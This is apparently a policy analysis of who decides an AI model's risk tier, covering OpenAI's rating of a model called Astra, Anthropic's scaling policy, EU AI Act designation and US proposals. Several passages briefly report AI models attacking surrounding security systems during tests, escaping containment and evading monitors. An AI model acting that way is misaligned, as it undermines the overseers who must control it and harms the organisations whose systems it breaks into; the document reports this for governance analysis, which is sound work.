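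On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first Critical model. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

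Irregular, an outside security company, confirmed that Astra was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system, so a stricter assessor might have left Astra at High. Irregular's results do not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because Irregular may have used tougher targets or given Astra less time.

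OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released Astra and published the system card. Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced cyber functions, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that require writing an exploit to demonstrate that a flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% in its ordinary configuration and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

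### The gap between designation and decision

The April 2025 definitions, read on their own, could suggest that a Critical rating would stop Astra's development. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Its appendix describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work, and on 1 September it applied the old definition.

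Some work on Astra continued throughout August under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the rule allowed this because it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and because the measures it announced on 7 August supplied the missing standard. This is a fair reading of the rule, but OpenAI itself interpreted the rule, wrote the standard and judged that it had met that standard.

OpenAI thus took the burdensome measures before it designated Astra as Critical, and it gave permission to release the model at the same time as the designation. Its rules allow this order, since the company is supposed to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and waiting for certainty would have been worse. But the public never saw a period in which Astra was officially Critical and the release decision was still open.

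The decision about a model can also reasonably differ from what its tier suggests, because OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do, and safeguards change how much of that ability an attacker can use. A Critical model behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a High model behind weak ones. The most serious incident of the summer, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved agents below Critical, the top tier, since Astra was the first model to reach it.

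The release decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the evidence on that is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol, and OpenAI has further protections behind the refusals. In tests of whether a model would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, OpenAI found that its monitors could identify Astra's intentions less reliably than Sol's. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI weighed these findings and decided to release Astra, but another decision-maker could have accepted the same figures and decided to wait.

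### Anthropic and the biosafety model

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, modeled its tiers on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment for laboratories that handle microbes. Researchers can work with harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench at level 1, while Ebola virus requires the sealed suits or cabinets of level 4. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set up AI Safety Levels that similarly required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

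The analogy with biosafety levels works better for safeguards than for assigning levels. Microbiologists know how dangerous Ebola is because it has killed people, whereas Anthropic has to infer a new model's danger from tests. Safeguards still differ, because a laboratory keeps its viruses inside while an AI company wants customers to use its models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took the same kind of precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

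Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt it around regular risk reports and a published roadmap for safety work, and dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. With the same model, test results and risk estimate, Anthropic could therefore pause when it is well ahead and continue development when a rival is close behind. OpenAI has a similar rule about rivals, but it applies only after another company has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

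The policy's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons resemble OpenAI's. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI had reached much the same conclusion about Astra a few weeks earlier. This agreement slightly increases confidence in the estimates, although each company assessed its own model.

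### The conflict of interest

The obvious objection to self-classification is that the developer profits from a low tier. A higher tier can bring delays, expensive monitoring and restrictions on customers. OpenAI says that its new security standards came at "great cost" and delayed its research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, and that the state's attorney general alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. The incentive to choose a low tier exists whether or not a court accepts that allegation.

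A developer can also change its classification scheme. In 2025 OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the reduction to two levels as a streamlining. The company also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, and it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. These reasons are plausible, but no outside body had to agree to the changes. OpenAI's advisory group recommends changes to the framework, and the company's leadership approves them, as it does releases. OpenAI can also replace a test or choose a new pass mark, and it did both for Astra.

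Astra's classification is evidence against the simplest version of the objection. OpenAI gave the model its highest cyber rating even though the outside results left room to argue for the lower one. However, the rating didn't prevent the release, so the company had less reason to avoid it. The rating may even have helped to advertise the model to security teams. The pressure to underrate a model would be greatest if a Critical rating blocked a profitable release, which was not the case for Astra. OpenAI has since decided, again on its own, to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards, so it is capable of giving up revenue for a while.

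Developers can reasonably reply that nobody else has the access or the speed to classify their models. OpenAI introduced new controls within days of its first worrying results. A regulator that had to request the model, find qualified testers and hold a hearing could hardly have acted as quickly. Good tests also require versions of the model without the usual refusals, which a company has strong reasons not to share.

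Developers can share access with outside groups, and to some extent they already do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before release and recorded 57.8% on a virology test, close to OpenAI's 55.78%, though SecureBio excluded refused questions. OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal models, source code and training data. ITPro attributes the agreements to political pressure, while OpenAI says they support its commitments under an accord with the White House. The four groups will examine whether models behave as intended and whether the monitoring works. In the arrangements ITPro describes, none of them chooses a model's tier or decides whether to release it.

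The reply is therefore a strong argument for the developer making the first estimate but a weak one for it making the policy decision, because testing Astra requires access to the model and deciding how large a chance of a major cyberattack the public should bear does not. That decision requires a stated limit, which OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its findings at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, subject to the board committee's oversight. The 2025 framework requires the group to review all covered deployments, so it is unclear whether "may" refers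 only to the additional reviews or gives staff more discretion.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from the Preparedness Framework, to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework relies on legal thresholds for computation, which the Preparedness Framework does not use, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A model's status under the company's rules can therefore differ from its legal status.

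## The European Union's designation of models with systemic risk

OpenAI decided both where its tiers begin and which tier Astra belongs in. Under European Union law, the developer makes only part of that decision. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides general-purpose AI models (models that can competently do a wide range of tasks) into two tiers. The provider of an ordinary model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the dangers the model poses, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Being in the higher tier doesn't by itself prevent a model's release.

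Springlex's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, security or fundamental rights. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

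The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with each other rather than measuring harm. The most advanced model would meet it even if every model were harmless. If all models became dangerous, one well behind the leaders could fall outside the definition despite being as dangerous as the leaders of a few years earlier.

### From training run to designation

*Article 51*, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes online, classifies a model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation, including benchmarks, shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

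The Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. The provider may argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the provider does not substantiate this well enough, the Commission must reject the argument, and the model stays in the higher tier.
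4. The Commission may designate a model that it discovers without a notification. It may also designate one on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
5. The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII may request a reassessment after six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.
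6. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

When a provider reports a training run above 10²⁵ operations, its duties apply by law without a designation from the Commission, which acts only if the provider contests them. Most models in the higher tier may never be formally designated.

The burden of proof depends on whether a model is above or below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Above it, the statute takes a precautionary approach: the provider must show that the model presents no systemic risk, and inconclusive evidence leaves the model in the higher tier. Below it, the provider must still notify the Commission if tests reveal high-impact capabilities, but there is no presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission would have to make the case against a reluctant provider. Two equally capable models therefore face different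 burdens of proof if one is just above the threshold and the other just below.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that contests the presumption must base its argument on what the model can do. A company with a very capable model therefore seems to have few grounds for a challenge, even if the model has strong safeguards. This makes sense, because a company could otherwise cite its safeguards to escape the law that requires them.

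The right to reassessment is also narrow. The provider must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence can't use this procedure and would presumably have to go to court.

### The computation threshold

Developers can estimate the computation used in training by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters (the values a model learns), and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Each parameter takes about two operations while the model processes a token, and about four more while the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

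6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is 3.6 times the European threshold. The table compares it with some other invented models.

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 400 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
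| 40 billion, out of 400 billion in total | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold when its developer trains it on 13% more text, a change that is unlikely to make a safe model dangerous. The last model has as many parameters as the first but uses only a tenth of them for each token, a common way to save computation. This puts it well below the threshold, though it might be nearly as capable.

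Training computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. With similar methods and data, a model trained with more computation is usually more capable, but better methods or data can produce the same capability with less computation. The law counts the cumulative computation used in training, so a provider has to add the computation from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, to the figure from the simple formula. It doesn't count the computation a model uses after training, although a model can often do more when it uses more computation on a task.

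The proxy is useful mainly because a company can forecast it before it has a model to test. Officials can also check it without deciding which benchmarks fairly test biological or cyber ability.

Researchers can estimate how many models a given threshold would cover and how capable those models are, but choosing the threshold is a policy decision. It depends on how many harmless models it is worth burdening to catch one dangerous model, and therefore on how burdensome the duties are and how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model. California and New York chose 10²⁶ operations, which would leave out the 400-billion-parameter model in the first row. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would prohibit training above 10²⁷, which is 100 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

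Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change. It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. A regulator that wanted to track danger would probably lower it, because better algorithms allow a company to reach a given ability with less computation. One that wanted to supervise only the leading models would raise it, because the most advanced models keep improving and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. The threshold in force at the end of July 2026 was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

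The main alternative is to test capabilities directly. Koessler and colleagues would use computation only to select models for closer examination, and the Act similarly lets providers contest the presumption. Article 51 also requires the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to identify high-impact capabilities. Better benchmarks would make the classification reflect more accurately what models can do, but someone would still have to choose a cutoff, as OpenAI did for its biology tests.

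### The Annex XIII criteria

To designate a model by its own decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, another page of the firm's copy of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or substitutes such as its cost, duration or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
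- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The Act doesn't assign weights to these criteria, and only the one for business users includes a numerical threshold. The first three describe how a company made the model, the next two what it can do, and the last two how many people use it. None requires an estimate of the probability of a specified harm. The Commission could therefore designate a moderately capable model because millions of people use it, or a little-used one because it does well on dangerous tasks. A program that could design toxins but do nothing else would probably not qualify, because the tier covers only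 general-purpose models.

This flexibility helps the Commission designate a model that falls just below 10²⁵, but it also makes designations harder to predict and to challenge. The Commission can also amend the criteria it applies, though less freely than OpenAI can amend its own framework, because the Parliament and the member states can object.

### The scientific panel

A scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to it in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and they serve renewable two-year terms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), their tasks under Article 68 of the Act include advising on which models belong in the higher tier, helping to develop benchmarks,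 and warning of systemic risks.

The panel can issue a formal warning called a "qualified alert". The Commission's *Article 90* allows one if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for the higher tier. The panel can therefore issue an alert about a risk even if nobody disputes the model's tier. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but a majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must support the alert.

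The alert doesn't bind the Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, gives the AI Office two weeks to act on the alert or close it. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information before then. If it acts, it can demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. The Commission may also go on to designate the model. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had a similar relationship with its scientific panel.

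The rules protect the experts' independence from AI companies better than their independence from the Commission. Members can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their interests publicly. But the Commission selects them, and it appoints the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation. The Commission's AI Office and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, run the secretariat.

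The panel may also need help from the Commission, which makes the designation decision, to get evidence about whether a model is dangerous. If a member assigned to a task needs a company's documents, at least a third of the panel must authorise a request to the Commission's AI Office. The request must show that the member could not do the task without the documents, and the office may still refuse.

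The Red Book committee thought assessors and regulators needed to talk, so it might not have objected to such close contact. The Commission doesn't profit from a low tier as a developer does, but it may have political reasons to hesitate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. An independent panel is useful here because it can put its concerns on record. The Commission must normally publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the rules don't specifically mention alerts, so the public might not learn of one.

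### The providers' own tiers

The Act doesn't state how much risk may remain after a provider adds safeguards. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to doing so. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Soares reported that X had signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta had not signed.

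The safety and security chapter adds a second layer of classification within the Act's higher tier. A company must normally define its own "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, though the company may add other measures, including risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the level the current model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the company may use a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

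The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must justify this method and include a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The Code requires companies to set an acceptance criterion but does not supply one. Suppose two companies each find that their model could help a trained biologist recreate a known virus. One company might treat that ability as unacceptable, while the other might accept it as long as filters block most dangerous requests. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their choices.

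The rule requiring an unreached tier is meant to make companies plan ahead, but it also means that a company can't treat its top tier as final. Since Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI would need a higher tier to follow the Code, unless the separate document it wrote for European and Californian law already includes one. The rule itself doesn't prevent a company from adding a tier each time a model reaches the top one, then judging the old top tier acceptable.

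Different bodies make the value judgements at each layer. European legislators chose the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission can change it. The Commission also decides which models below the threshold deserve the same treatment. Once a model is in the higher tier, its developer makes the first decision about how much danger is acceptable, although the people exposed to it might choose differently.

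The Commission can challenge that decision. It can ask a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). To use those powers, it would have to decide case by case what is acceptable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has suggested a rather strict view, saying in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Neither the Act nor the Code contains that rule. Taken literally, it would penalise companies for candid classifications, since OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rating Astra High instead of Critical.

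### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Fines for failings such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The new powers took effect just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

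In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered model security, evaluations by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. The AI Office is using these requests to check whether providers comply with the law, not to reconsider which tier a model belongs in.

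The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions about models escaping containment. On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked them to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessments. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Some news outlets had already described the requests as an investigation, but Virkkunen said that requests always come first and that an investigation was a possible next step.

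The panel met again on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's questions to the companies and its plans for work on several risks, but mentions no qualified alert. No Commission designation or successful challenge to the presumption appears to have become public by then either. This is weak evidence of how many models are in the higher tier, because a model above 10²⁵ operations enters it without a designation. A successful challenge could also be hard to spot, because the published list only has to include models that remain in the tier.

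The first serious dispute has been about when the Act applies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market. An unnamed official gave a slightly different answer in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

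Both versions would cover the Hugging Face break-in if the Commission can show an effect on the European market. But under both, the law would apply only after the safeguards had failed. That fits awkwardly with Article 52, under which a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. A model can thus be identified under the law as a likely systemic risk while it is still in the laboratory, but on the official's reading the company's duties there would begin only after an escape.

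The Commission also has limited means to check what companies tell it. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few, and it took the EU months to get access to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments. It can use a company's records to check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations, but it will often need the model itself to check a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

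## American and British plans of 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The American and British governments see a new model before release only if the developer agrees. Six plans, one of them from 2025, would formalise or replace this arrangement. Under all six, someone outside the company would examine the most capable models. The plans differ much more over who would set the limit: an intelligence chief, a group of agencies, Congress or ministers.

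### Covered frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order creates a single category, the "covered frontier model", for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials had 60 days to build a classified process for testing those capabilities, choose the threshold at which a model becomes covered, and design a voluntary framework with developers.

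Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. An unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or clearance.

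The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the determination. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. It isn't entirely clear what the director determines. Read literally, the order refers to the threshold, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as also covering whether a particular model qualifies. That makes sense, since a developer that asks about its model needs an answer. On that reading, the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, using tests that the NSA helped to design.

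*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives an intelligence agency a job that could have gone to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA knows more than any AI company about who is attacking American computers and how, which is where a company's estimate of cyber risk is weakest. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers and may want early access to a capable model for its own purposes. That gives it a reason to put a model in the category, just as the developer has a reason to keep it out.

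Designation has few formal consequences. The developer doesn't have to hand over the model, and the order sets no level of ability at which the government would ask for a delay. The order therefore contains a capability threshold but no acceptance criterion. The category also leaves out biology, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) doubts that the arrangement was voluntary in practice. While officials were still designing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. If she is right, the government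 already has a way to stop a model, but no published risk limit governs when it does so.

### The dispute over secret criteria

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for defining a covered model. Officials finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported in September that they still had not released it. The news site Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Two of the companies under review therefore know more about the rules than their smaller competitors, their customers and most of the public do.

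There are good reasons to classify the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a realistic hacking test might reveal flaws in software that people still use. Semafor's columnist adds that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also suspects that there is little to hide. He compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to become safe, and doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe.

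The columnist concedes the critics' main point, that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars. His claim that there is little to hide also weakens the case for secrecy. If the threshold is a rough first attempt, publishing it would reveal little and would let outside researchers point out mistakes.

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She compares the review to export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels at which its rules applied, but kept its assessment methods secret. Companies could work out their obligations without knowing how officials broke codes. For AI, she wants the government to publish which kinds of ability trigger designation, the standard of evidence, and the procedure the NSA director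 follows, so that developers can predict before training ends whether a model will face review.

This distinction is useful because it separates the test from the threshold. The test's contents help produce the estimate, and disclosing them can spoil that estimate. The threshold is a policy choice, which officials can usually disclose without revealing the test questions. Publishing the threshold might still show an adversary which attacks the government fears most, but a description as general as OpenAI's definition of Critical would reveal very little about those fears.

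The comparison with encryption is also weaker because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a company that has never seen a classified test cannot tell what a pass mark of 70% means. The government would have to describe its threshold in words, and OpenAI's classification of Astra showed how much room for interpretation words can leave. De Mooy suggests adding a public screen, based on computation or capability, only to tell developers that a review is likely. She accepts that computation would not measure risk.

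Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a designation. De Mooy wants developers to get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and a right to appeal to another authority. She wants each review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, from clearance to restriction under a named law. If the time limit passes before a review ends, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government can invoke a specific legal power. The public would get annual statistics on the number, length and results of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction.

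The public is now getting less information than before. De Mooy says that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the NSA covered one model this year and declined to cover a stronger one next year, outsiders would not know whether the tests or the threshold had changed or the NSA had made an exception. They might not even know about either decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more generally to accepting important claims about AI on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can check.

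### Hazard levels modelled on nuclear facilities

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document of November 2026 that names no author or sponsor, proposes a public scale of AI hazard levels. It objects that companies now decide for themselves "which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough". Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly make both decisions, setting the hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

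The document cites as models for the scale biosafety levels, which also inspired Anthropic's tiers, and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The department's three categories are based on how far significant effects from an uncontrolled release could reach: beyond the site in category 1, only within the site in category 2, and only close to the release in category 3.

For categories 2 and 3, the department converts this into a published threshold amount for each radioactive isotope. Analysts divide the amount of each isotope in the facility by its threshold, then add up the fractions. If the total is one or more, the facility belongs in the category. In an invented example, the threshold is 10 grams for one isotope and 200 grams for another. A facility with 6 grams of the first and 100 grams of the second has a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it belongs in the category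 even though neither isotope alone would put it there.

This works because physicists can estimate the radiation dose people would receive if a gram of a given isotope escaped. Someone must still decide how large a dose counts as significant. After that, an inspector with an inventory and a table can classify a building without further value judgements.

An AI model has no comparable quantity to measure. The nearest equivalent is training computation, but the ability a company gets from a given amount of computation keeps growing, while the danger of a gram of plutonium stays the same. A model's hacking skill and its knowledge of virology also lack the kind of shared unit that lets people add up fractions for different radioactive isotopes.

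One feature of the nuclear scheme would carry over to AI. It sorts facilities by the harm an unmitigated release would cause, so a strong containment building does not lower the hazard rating. For AI, this would mean assigning the hazard level to a version of the model without its usual refusals, and only then deciding which safeguards it needs. OpenAI already tests its models in roughly this way.

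The anonymous document would place federal examiners, like those who oversee large banks, inside the leading AI companies. They would have full access to facilities and models and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. But the document omits important rules on who assigns a model to a level, what a company can do if it disagrees, and whether an examiner can stop a release. The scale is also meant to measure hazard, yet the plan would give "riskier" models stronger protection. A dangerous model that a company keeps on an isolated computer might rank high for hazard but low for risk.

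For military AI, the document proposes separate safety standards, independent testing before deployment, and civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or misrepresent what their systems can do. Liability might discourage a company from distorting its estimates, though a court would usually act only after the harm had occurred.

### Fifty casualties or $1 billion

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

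Under the draft, developers would test their own models and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the listed kinds. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it. Under the policy framework behind the bill, which Anthropic published in June, the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly research spending on AI exceeded $1 billion.

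The two figures were already in some use. Baker Botts says that the bill borrows language from California's recent AI laws. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors used the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident because certain frontier AI laws use them. The figures are becoming a convention, which makes laws and studies easier to compare but does not show that 50 is the right number.

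Anthropic's two cut-offs, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. If legislators regarded Anthropic's cut-offs as equally bad, they would be valuing each casualty at $20 million ($1 billion ÷ 50) and counting a serious injury as much as a death. They may not have intended that exchange rate, but someone has to choose how the two numbers compare when writing a rule that includes both.

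Both figures measure severity. The bill would still need a level of likelihood to complete its acceptance criterion, and "foreseeable" and "near-term" do not supply one. The following forecasts are invented:

| Forecast for the coming year | Expected deaths | More than 50 casualties in one event? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of one attack that kills 60 people | 18 | Yes |
| 0.1% chance of one attack that kills a million people | 1,000 | Yes |
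| 500 separate attacks that each kill two people | 1,000 | No |

A judge might halt the model in the first row because the attack is fairly likely, and allow the one in the second because 999 times out of 1,000 nothing would happen. Tiers based on expected harm would rank the second model as riskier than the first. The model in the third row might not be restricted at all unless the law added separate attacks together. The judge would have to decide how much risk is acceptable while appearing only to apply a number that Congress had chosen.

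The standard of proof also favours release. OpenAI has placed models in a higher tier because it could not rule out that they belonged there. But under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was foreseeable and near, so uncertainty would normally help the developer. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed AI incident has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the department would have to rely on forecasts. The estimates in the Oxford section suggest that experts on both sides could honestly give the judge figures that differ by a factor of ten.

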